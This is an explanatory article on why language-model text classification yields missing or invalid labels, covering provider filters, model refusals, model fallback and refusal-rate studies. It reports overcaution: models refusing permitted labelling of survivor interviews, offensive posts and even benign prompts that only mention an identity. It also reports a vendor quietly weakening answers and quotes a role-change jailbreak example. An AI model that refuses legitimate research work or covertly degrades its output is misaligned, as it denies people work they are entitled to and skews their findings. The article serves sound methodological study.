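# Safety filters and refusals as a source of invalid outputs in text classification with language models

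## How do language models classify text, and what makes an output invalid?

Text classification is the task of assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" for a tweet, or "riot" or "assassination" for a news report. Researchers used to pay trained people to do this, or build a small statistical program from thousands of texts that people had already labelled. Many now use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can label thousands of short texts in minutes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) mentions survey answers, interview transcripts and political speech among the material that social scientists label this way.

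An invalid output is any response from which the researcher cannot read a label in the classification scheme. The cause may be a dropped internet connection, a reply that ran too long, or a safeguard. Safeguards produce invalid outputs when the company serving the model blocks the text or when the model declines to classify it. Because safeguards tend to stop particular kinds of text, the remaining labels can misrepresent the whole collection.

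### From codebook to label

Classification starts with a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. The same text can be labeled differently under different definitions. Casanova and colleagues point out that an insult about someone's playing may count as toxic in a study of online games but fall outside a study of hate speech, because it targets no protected group.

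*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) includes one complete run, which uses a codebook with twelve categories of political violence in Pakistan. The entry for RIOT gives a definition (a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent), a clarification that neither group can be a state force, a passage that counts as a riot and a passage that does not.

The codebook goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Most systems split the prompt into a system prompt, with the standing instructions, and a user prompt, with the text to label. In their prompt, Halterman and Keith tell the model to use only the provided labels, list all twelve entries, give a news report and end with a reminder to write only the label. In the report, Shia schoolboys demonstrate for the release of a detained student, Rangers (a paramilitary force) meet them at a barricade, and scuffles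 and firing follow.

A short program then sends the prompt to a model, which runs either on a company's servers or on the researcher's own machine. The program reaches a company's model through an API, which lets one program use another over the internet. Halterman and Keith chose models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

What comes back is generated text, and this is where a language model differs from an older classifier. The older program computes a score for each category and returns the highest, so it always returns a category. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, adds one token to the text and repeats. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give a formula for this step, which in shorter notation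 is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that token *i* comes next and *zᵢ* is a score for that token, which the model computes from the input and from numbers it learned in training. The sum in the denominator runs over the model's whole vocabulary. "RIOT" is one possible continuation of the prompt, and "I'm sorry" is another.

For the schoolboys' demonstration, the model Mistral-7B wrote VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. Then, despite the reminder, it added an explanation and a note, and broke off after the word "Therefore". In the last step, a program called a parser reads a label from the response. Halterman and Keith's parser compared the beginning of the output with the list of valid labels, found a match and ignored the rest.

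The label in that response was readable after the cutoff only because it came first. Fang and colleagues asked a model to score how specific a student's study goal was, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the first response was a long essay with the score in its last line. A length limit would have cut off the score. Free-form replies also vary in wording ("two", "this conversation scores a 2"), so Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format. The format is usually JSON, a notation of named fields and values.

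Structured output helps a great deal with format. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, promises that the model will not invent a value outside the permitted list. It also warns that a refusal or a length limit can still prevent a valid response, and that the model can make up a permitted value when the text is unrelated to the schema, so a valid label can still be wrong.

### Commercial and open-weight models, and where the safeguards sit

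Researchers can use a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service, because the owner does not publish the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. An open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral-7B, has weights that anyone can download and run locally, which is how the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines open weights. Users can also retrain these models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, warns that some will do so to get around the built-in safeguards.

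Researchers can run open-weight models on their own computers or use them through a hosted service. Fang and colleagues' tutorial, for example, calls a Llama model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. They recommend local models for personal data because a hosted service requires the researcher to send the texts to an outside company. Someone classifying interviews about abuse may therefore have a privacy reason to run the model locally, apart from any concern about refusals.

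A provider filter is a classifier that the company serving the model runs separately and that can block a request or a response. Microsoft, for example, passes both the prompt and the reply through classifiers for harmful content. A model refusal is text in which the model itself declines to give the label.

Models learn to refuse during safety training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers train the model on requests paired with approved replies, some of which are refusals, and then reward the kinds of reply that human raters or other models prefer. This teaches the model a general tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of forbidden subjects, so it may also refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

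An open-weight model run locally has no provider filter, but its tendency to refuse is in its weights. A hosted open-weight model can be subject to both refusals and a provider filter. Microsoft, for example, applies default safety settings to every model on its Foundry service except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

### Kinds of invalid output

Seven kinds cover most of what a researcher will meet.

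- Blocked request: a provider filter returns an error or block code. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tested models by asking them to repeat texts, the service of the Chinese company DeepSeek returned error 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk".
- Refusal: the model declines in its own words. A typical GPT-5 reply in the same tests contained "I can't repeat".
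- Hedge: the model does not settle on one label. Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a sentence from a party manifesto.
- Truncated answer: the reply hits a length limit before the label is complete, as in `{"label": "self-ha`.
- Malformed answer: the reply does not have the required form. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a project that used a model to extract experimental results from engineering articles, received "I'd be happy to." and no results.
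- Label outside the scheme: the model returns a 3 on a scale that runs from 0 to 2.
- Transport error: the request or the reply is lost on the way. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models detect offensive content, logged "Max retries exceeded" after a failed connection to a server.

These categories are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that when the company's safety classifiers stop a request, the reply has a success code (HTTP 200) and the stop reason "refusal". This is a blocked request despite the name, and a program that checks only for error codes will miss it. Some refusals are also unrelated to safety. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that GPT-4.1 declined to repeat long texts because repeating so much was "not practical here".

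Refusals can also be indirect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, codes explicit and implicit non-compliance separately, along with apologies and hedges. None of the 77 non-compliant replies in its hand-checked sample contained a hedge, which suggests that hedging and refusing are separate behaviours. This is weak evidence about labelling, however, because the sample covered harmful requests rather than labelling tasks. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a test of models that grade other models' output, records refusals flagged by the provider separately from replies its parser could not read.

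Many invalid outputs have nothing to do with safety. For example, in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) compared ways of classifying text on 32 datasets in eight languages. The datasets contained tweets to sort by sentiment, Bible sentences to sort by topic, and voice assistant commands to sort by intent (60 categories) and by domain (18). They tested GPT-4 and three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. The models kept explaining their answers despite instructions in the prompt not to. Even after Vajjala and Shimangaud added a tool called Instructor to control the form of the output, every model still gave some explanations beyond the label, in as many as 10% of outputs for some of the open-weight models. They scored these outputs as classification errors.

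A request to set an alarm would trigger few safeguards, so the 10% is a failure of format and partly a consequence of the scoring rule. Halterman and Keith's parser would have accepted an explanation that followed a valid label. So would the parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of models that imitate survey respondents, which accepts surrounding prose if it finds a valid answer. Whether an output is invalid depends on the parser as well as the model, so two studies can report different failure rates from identical replies.

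Large label schemes can also lead to invalid outputs. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's outputs by hand. None of 24 outputs broke the rules about permitted labels with the twelve-category Pakistan codebook, but 45% of 62 did with a 142-category scheme for party manifestos, where the model gave several labels at once or invented new ones. Mistral-7B is small and old by now, and structured output should prevent invented labels. Length remains a problem when researchers ask for more than a label. In *templar* (2026), a project on standard templates for radiology reports, 115 of 409 outputs from local models failed strict parsing, mostly because they were incomplete. Those outputs were long structured documents. A one-word label is rarely incomplete, but a label with a written rationale can be.

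### Prevalence, accuracy and F1

Prevalence is the share of texts that belong to a category. If 50 of 1,000 posts contain a threat, the prevalence of threats is 5%. Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the correct label. It can be misleadingly high when the category of interest is rare. A program that labels every post "no threat" would be 95% accurate in this example but would find none of the threats. Fang and colleagues advise using accuracy only when the categories are of similar size.

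F1 deals with this by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of the posts labelled "threat" that really are threats, and recall is the share of the real threats that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 50 posts should be flagged and a model flags 60, 40 of them correctly, it has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. A program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero. With several categories, macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, while weighted F1 gives larger categories more weight. Computing any of these measures requires a rule for texts the model did not label, and studies use different rules.

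### Why sensitive research is most exposed

Microsoft's filter sorts text into four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Researchers in public health or criminology could use the same categories to code their data. Research on hate speech, abuse, suicide and violence needs texts that contain these things, so the text that triggers a safeguard is often the text being studied.

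The filter's severity scale, which runs from safe through low and medium to high, shows how close the overlap is. Microsoft places generic medical, scientific and educational uses of sensitive words at the safe level, which the filter never blocks. First-person accounts rank higher. A person's experience of violence counts as low even when it shows no violent intent. Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under low, including accounts of seeking professional help, but also lists personal experiences of self-harm or suicide under medium, beside fantasies and wishes. Historical references to the Holocaust count as medium even when they do not endorse it, and a slur in a research paper counts as low. Interviews with survivors, posts from support forums and oral histories consist largely of such passages.

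Models also sometimes refuse to process violent or offensive text. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The most common reason they gave was that the survivors' descriptions were too graphic, even though the prompts stated that researchers were asking. In some replies, they declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", which the interviews did not do. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of how AI editing shifts the views expressed in posts, models refused to edit some human-written posts that contained hate speech or other offensive content. Neither task was strictly classification, but both gave models the same kind of text.

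Including a codebook in the prompt adds to the risk of triggering a safety filter. Halterman and Keith's prompt includes the codebook's definitions and examples with every news report, including one passage about workers with bullet wounds and another about a crowd setting checkposts on fire. They ran their models locally, without a filter. On a hosted service that scans the whole prompt, the filter would scan those passages even when the news report described a peaceful march.

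## What happens when a provider's filter blocks a text?

On a hosted service, a label can go missing at three points. The input filter can block the prompt before the model processes it, the model can refuse to label the text, or the output filter can withhold the reply.

The same model can run behind different filters. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of security partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The same text could be labeled under one name and blocked under the other. Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, so a block is weak evidence that a text is dangerous.

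If the news report about the schoolboys' demonstration in Pakistan were sent to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, classifiers would first rate the prompt in each of the four harm categories, as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains. If they rated the violence medium or high, the program would by default receive an error instead of a label. If they rated it low, the model would write a label and the classifiers would then rate the reply. A one-word label such as RIOT contains little that they could flag. If the prompt also asks for a quoted passage as evidence, the reply repeats the violent material, and the filter could block it even after accepting the prompt.

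Services differ in how much of the prompt their filters scan. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of the Azure documentation, the four harm ratings apply only to the latest user message. A codebook full of violent examples would therefore not be rated if it were in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's checks for Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Moving the codebook to the system prompt would therefore not avoid these checks.

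### Error codes and settings

The table shows what a program receives when a filter blocks a text (HTTP 200 means success, and HTTP 400 means a rejected request). It is based on Microsoft's documentation, Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API and *Safety and content filters* for Gemini through Google Cloud, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

| Service | Filter stops the prompt | Filter stops the reply |
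|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | HTTP 400, code `content_filter` | HTTP 200, finish reason `content_filter`, usually no text |
| Gemini API | HTTP 400, code `safety`, `prohibited_content`, `blocklist` or `jailbreak` | HTTP 400, code `safety` |
| Gemini through Google Cloud | A block reason such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and no answer | Finish reason `SAFETY`, `SPII` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, empty content |
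| Claude API | HTTP 200, stop reason `refusal`, empty content | HTTP 200, stop reason `refusal`, sometimes after partial text |

A program that checks only for errors would catch a blocked prompt on Azure but miss a blocked reply. In Google Cloud's sample code, a blocked reply comes back as the Python value `None`. A script that doesn't check for this value would save it as the word "None", which could be mistaken for a category in many codebooks.

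By default, Azure blocks prompts and replies rated medium severity or higher, so text rated safe or low passes. Customers can set the threshold separately for each category, and for prompts and replies. The strictest setting also blocks low-severity text, while the loosest one available without approval blocks only high-severity text. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, only approved customers can turn the filter off or have it report severity without blocking.

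When Azure blocks a prompt, the error can include the filter's rating for each category. In Microsoft's sample, the prompt is rated high for hate and self-harm, medium for violence and safe for sexual content. A researcher who saves the whole error, rather than just the status code 400, can see which category caused the block.

Azure also runs a classifier that checks prompts for attempts to break the model's rules. Microsoft's example of such an attack tells the model that it is now a chatbot called Yendys with no limitations. Datasets of real chatbot conversations will contain messages like this. The classifier has no severity scale, so users have no threshold to loosen.

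Azure's filter may also work unevenly across a collection. Microsoft trained and tested its four harm classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. When the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and adds a note to the response. A text that the filter blocks in one run may therefore get through in the next, even with the same model.

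Google's default is more permissive. Its adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safeguards. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the developer turns them on. The developer can choose to block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, content with a medium or high probability, or content with a low probability or above.

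The Gemini API's safety ratings measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes worse violence. Google Cloud's default method uses both probability and severity, so the same threshold can block different texts on the two services.

Some blocks remain even when every adjustable filter is off. Google always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, under the code `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, which it says usually means child sexual abuse material. Survivors' testimony and case files about child abuse are the obvious research texts at risk, but CRADLE Bench, a test of how well models detect mental-health crises, also ran into this code. On Google Cloud, another fixed filter stops replies that contain sensitive personal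 information (`SPII`), which could include a rationale that quotes a patient's name and address.

DeepSeek's error is less informative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* recorded the message "Content Exists Risk", which gives no category or severity. OpenAI's own service can also reject a prompt outright. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported a 400 error with the code `invalid_prompt` for what the user described as ordinary programming code. This is one person's account from the time of OpenAI's o1 models, and it doesn't show how often such rejections occur.

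One of the seven stop reasons in Claude's API is `refusal`, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, its newest Fable model, among the models that return it. A second field gives the policy area: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` or `general_harms`. The field is empty when none of these fits. There is no separate code for hate, violence or self-harm, so a researcher classifying such texts would probably see `general_harms` and learn little from it.

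The `reasoning_extraction` category can stop a labelling job even if every text is harmless. Researchers often ask a model to reason before it gives a label, for example in a JSON field called "reasoning". Anthropic lists this kind of field among the common causes of the block and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Because every text is sent with the same prompt template, the whole collection could fail.

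A filter can also block Claude's reply partway through. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text, which would include any label already in it.

### Blocked texts in real projects

Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, encountered Azure's filter while trying to find emergency patients with a history of jail or prison. Hospitals' diagnosis codes rarely record this history, and they picked up under 5% of the cases in 1,000 notes the team had labelled by hand. The team then sent 200 of the notes to GPT-4 through Azure, gave it the same definitions the human annotators had used, and required it to answer in JSON.

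The filter prevented a usable response for three of the 200 notes. Huang and colleagues excluded these notes from the analysis. They did not remove the words that triggered it and try again, because those words might be relevant to whether the patient had been incarcerated.

On the remaining notes, GPT-4 found every history of incarceration but correctly classified only 61.1% of the notes without one. The three missing notes could not have changed these results much. The published figures imply that about 112 of the 200 notes were positive. If all three missing notes were positive and counted as misses, sensitivity would fall from 100% to about 97%. The 1.5% block rate comes from one hospital network's notes under an early version of the filter, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

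Some Azure customers report far more trouble. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a transcription tool for psychiatrists. The filter consistently blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", even after the developers had loosened the settings and asked for an exemption. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about vaccines. "Do they contain poisons?" passed the filter, but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced a 400 error.

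Changing the filter may not help if the model itself is refusing. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes written apologies in response to requests about booking medical appointments, even though the violence and self-harm filters were set to block as little as possible. The replies were text rather than error codes, which suggests that the model refused.

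The forum posts are evidence that harmless clinical text can trigger a filter, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people whose systems work have little reason to post. The replies are also not always reliable. A moderator told Rota that nobody can fully turn off Azure's filter, but according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, approved customers can.

### When a different model answers

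Some services pass a flagged request to another model instead of stopping it. The researcher may then receive a valid label from a model they did not choose.

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safety filters flagged health questions in the first days of Claude Fable 5. At launch, the model had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 consumer health questions, and entered each one once through the Claude website between June 9 and 12, 2026. Two reviewers coded the responses independently and agreed on 94.8% of them.

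Adiniaev and colleagues defined three outcomes before they began:

- Fallback: a notice appeared before any answer, and the request went to Opus 4.8.
- Truncation: Fable 5 began to answer, and a safety interruption cut it off.
- Refusal: no model gave a substantive answer.

They measured fallback and truncation. They could not measure refusal, because they did not record whether Opus 4.8 went on to answer.

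The filter sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%, 95% confidence interval 44.2% to 53.0%) to Opus 4.8 and cut off another 21 answers partway through. Fable 5 gave complete answers to the remaining 236. The alphabetical sample over-represented some types of question, but adjusting for this barely changed the share sent to Opus 4.8 (47.5% to 48.8%).

The rate varied by subject: 89% for cancer, 79% for reproduction and pregnancy, 68% for infectious disease and 26% for mental and behavioural health, though only 19 questions fell under mental health. Ordinary words about disease overlapped with the targets of Fable 5's filter, which caught 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and 21 of the 22 containing "survive". Those targets differed from Azure's categories, which might have led someone to expect the highest rate for mental health.

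Wording may also have played a part. The filter rerouted 63% of questions about prognosis or severity but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. However, questions about treatment also contain fewer disease terms, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. In one pair, "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" Each question was tried only once, so chance could explain this difference.

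The researchers put the same 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them. Fable 5's filter had rerouted only 25 of those 95. Declining and rerouting are different outcomes, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the small overlap suggests that changing providers can change which texts are affected without eliminating the gaps.

Anthropic had stated that fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure does not contradict the 48.6%, because it covers every kind of use and a session can contain many prompts. A company-wide average is therefore a poor guide to how often fallback will affect a specialised collection.

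The June rate is also out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic retrained the biology filter in August, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page now lists the model as legacy, and Anthropic's apps send flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

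### Does substitution happen through the API?

Anthropic's apps automatically switch a flagged request to another model, show a notice, and name the model that wrote the answer. The API, which a labelling program would normally use, returns `refusal` and no label for a flagged request unless the developer has turned on fallback. If the API had used the same filter in June, a program sending the same 500 questions would have had 243 of them blocked rather than rerouted.

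People who benchmarked Fable 5 encountered both behaviours. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that most of them used the API and received outright refusals. Others used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log. They had to search the logs to identify which answers came from Opus 4.8.

A researcher can turn on fallback to reduce missing labels. The response then includes the name of the model that answered in its `model` field, and Anthropic also adds a marker where one model takes over from another. Saving the `model` field with every label is the safer way to find substitutions, because after a switch Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, without a marker. This would affect someone who labels many texts in one long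 conversation. In June 2026, fallback did not work on Anthropic's batch interface, which handles large jobs.

Substitution can create a false difference between groups even when every text gets a label. Suppose that 20% of posts about cancer and 20% of posts about ear, nose, throat and eye problems express despair. Suppose also that Fable 5 detects 95% of those posts, Opus 4.8 detects 80%, and neither model raises false alarms. In the June study, the fallback rates for the two subjects were 89% and 27%. At those rates, the share of posts labelled as despairing would be

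$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cancer:}\quad & 0.20 \times (0.89 \times 0.80 + 0.11 \times 0.95) = 0.163\\
\text{ear, nose, throat and eye:}\quad & 0.20 \times (0.27 \times 0.80 + 0.73 \times 0.95) = 0.182
\end{aligned}
$$

Patients with cancer would appear less despairing only because a weaker model labelled more of their posts. The detection rates here are invented, and the real gap could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. A researcher who has saved the `model` field can measure the gap by running both models on the same sample.

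Hidden changes to a model's answers would be harder to catch than a block, because a weakened answer can look like any other valid response. At launch, Anthropic's policy was to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reported that the company apologised after a public outcry and promised to make the safeguard visible. The policy covered AI development, so it probably did not affect the labelling of interviews or social media posts.

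### Apps, APIs and changing filters

Apps and APIs can give different answers even when no substitution takes place. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They used 30 questions about suicide, ranging from statistics and advice to methods, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. In March 2026 the researchers sent each question 100 times to each model by each route, for a total of 30,000 responses. They then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each response answered the question directly, and its judgments agreed with those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

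Direct answers made up 77.4% of responses through APIs and 62.2% through apps. The gap was wider for riskier questions, at 80.1% versus 48.4% for the second-highest level of risk and 24.8% versus 4.6% for the highest. Gemini was an exception, with slightly more direct answers in its app (76.7%) than through its API (71.0%).

Cantor and colleagues cannot attribute the gap to filters alone. Apps add their own instructions and settings, while the API requests had no system prompt. Some API requests may also have been filtered, because the researchers reached GPT-5.3 and Grok through Microsoft's Foundry service with the default configuration, which includes Microsoft's filter. The study also counted refusals as indirect answers along with other responses, such as referrals to a crisis line and failed searches.

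Answering a question about suicide methods is also a different task from labelling a post that mentions suicide, so these percentages do not predict how many labels will go missing. The API may label posts that the ChatGPT app refuses, and a successful trial in the app does not guarantee that the API will work. A pilot test should therefore use the same service, model and settings as the full job.

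The material a model refuses can also change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* repeated its tests every two weeks and found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September.

Fable 5's filters changed even faster. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and suspended it on June 12 because of US export controls. The company brought it back on July 1 with an extra cybersecurity filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often, then loosened the biology filter in August. A collection labelled in June, July and August would have passed through three different sets of filters under one model name. On Google Cloud, by contrast, Google does not update the adjustable filters for a model version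 it has already released.

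## Why does a model itself decline to label a text?

A labelling request combines a task, such as "Classify this post as hateful or not hateful", with the post itself. The task can be harmless even when the post is vile. A model that declines to label a hateful post has usually reacted to the post's content, because nobody has asked it to write, spread or approve of anything hateful.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, put this distinction into symbols. An input *x* combines an instruction with a text. They set *t(x)* = 1 if the text is toxic, *g(x)* = 1 if the instruction is inadmissible (it asks the model to endorse hatred, for example), and *r* = 1 if the model's output *M(x)* is a refusal. The false refusals are then

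$$F = \{x : g(x) = 0 \ \text{and}\ r(M(x)) = 1\}$$

The definition does not include the toxicity of the text, *t(x)*. A request to name the group that a post insults has *g* = 0 however toxic the post is, and a request to make the insult harsher has *g* = 1 even if the original is mild.

A language model receives the codebook, the instruction and the post as a single sequence of tokens, and it does not neatly separate the post from the request to label it. Alarming words in the post can therefore make the whole request resemble a harmful one.

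Training may also include few examples of harmless tasks that involve harmful text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset for training models on human preferences, and found none that resembled a translation job. They suggest that this gap helps to explain why models process harmful text too readily. It could just as well lead models to refuse harmless tasks, because a model that has rarely seen such examples has to extrapolate, either from ordinary editing jobs or from direct requests for harm. This explanation is plausible but not established, since companies' private training data may be more varied than hh-rlhf.

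OpenAI, at least, intends its models to distinguish between a task and the content of the text. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how the models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version by the blogger thezvi, a model should not produce "restricted" content, which includes sensitive personal data, but may transform such content when the user supplies it. Labelling an interview seems to fall well within that permission. The exception is sexual content involving minors, which the rules forbid models even to transform, so a refusal to label such a text may be what OpenAI intended.

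OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models fall short of the Model Spec: training can lag behind the latest version, accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, miss unusual cases, or generalise in unintended ways. Any of these could cause a model to refuse to label a hateful post.

Dangerous words inside a harmless instruction do not always trigger a refusal. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, gave four models 340 harmless prompts that contained alarming words. In 35 of these, a safe instruction was applied to unsafe quoted text, as in a request to translate "How to make a bomb" into Spanish. Each model fully or partly refused only one or two of the 35. This included Qwen2-VL, which was not generally permissive, since it refused 12 of 25 questions about historical events such as the Srebrenica massacre. But the quoted example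 is a single short sentence, a much milder test than a page of testimony or a thread of racist posts.

### Refusals in three classification tasks

The most direct evidence on labelling comes from Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They tested 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between one and 32 billion parameters, on three classification tasks:

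- textual entailment: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- politeness: is a text polite?
- offensiveness: is a text offensive?

The prompts asked how a particular kind of person would label the text. The 15 personas were defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person", and the request was worded in nine ways. Testing every combination on every text would have been expensive, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues selected about 1,000 texts per category and paired each text with ten randomly drawn combinations of persona and wording. This produced 127,010 prompts for each model. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

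They counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI". This string matching is crude because the list also includes "no,", which could begin a genuine answer to "Would a Muslim person classify this text as offensive?"

On average, the models refused 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 1.37% of the entailment prompts. Two old models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, account for much of this. Without them, the averages fall to about 5.1%, 1.7% and 0.03%, though the order of the tasks stays the same. The median for offensiveness is only about 2%, so a typical model in the study refused far less often than the 14.68% average.

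The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for eight of the 16 models. The last two columns split the offensiveness results by prompt wording. Open wording did not restrict the model's answer, while forced choice instructed it to pick one of two options and answer only with the label.

| Model | Entailment | Politeness | Offensiveness | Offensiveness, open wording | Offensiveness, forced choice |
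|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56 | 35.69 | 87.36 | 74.29 | 94.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 23.45 | 54.64 | 7.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 6.12 | 12.37 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.15 | 11.86 | 17.27 | 51.98 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 7.71 | 13.18 | 39.65 | 0 |

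Refusals in the Llama family almost disappeared between Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. The Llama 3.2 models are also smaller than the Llama 2 models, but size can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the same size and the refusal rate on offensiveness prompts still fell from 23% to 6%. Refusals also fell in newer Qwen models. They rose in Gemma, from almost none in the first generation to 13% of the offensiveness prompts in Gemma 2 9B. Someone who needs a label for every text therefore can't assume that a newer version of a model will refuse less often.

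These models all date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may behave quite differently. The study is more useful for showing what makes refusals more or less likely than for its refusal rates.

It also does not show how much of the gap between tasks comes from the question and how much from the texts. The offensiveness prompts asked a more sensitive question than the entailment prompts, but they also contained more offensive texts. Separating the two effects would require asking different questions about the same texts, such as whether a racist post is offensive, what language it is in, and whether it mentions a place. If the model declined to answer all three, the content would be the likely cause.

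### Personas and wording

The personas come closer to such a test because each text received its personas at random, so the task and the mix of texts stayed the same while a word or two of the prompt changed. On entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 13B refused 73% of prompts that asked how a Black person would answer, 49% for a white person and 2% for a man. The correct label does not depend on the reader's race, and there was nothing offensive to classify, so an identity term in the prompt was enough to trigger a refusal.

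Averaged over all models and tasks, refusals were most frequent for the Black (14.67%) and white (12.34%) personas and least frequent for the able-bodied one (4.24%).

Most researchers ask for a label without giving the model a persona, which can reduce refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the offensiveness task with and without personas. Dropping the persona lowered the refusal rate of Qwen1.5 32B by 17.27 percentage points, to zero, and that of Gemma 2 9B by 13.15 points, to almost zero. The rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 23% to about 9%, but Llama 2 13B still refused about 75% of the time.

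This suggests that many refusals by the Qwen and Gemma models had little to do with offensive content. The models may have been objecting to the task of speaking for a social group. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues quote several replies that object to the task. Some models replied that an AI has no personal opinions, some asked for more context, and others called it inappropriate to judge the text at all. Their string matching counted all of these replies together.

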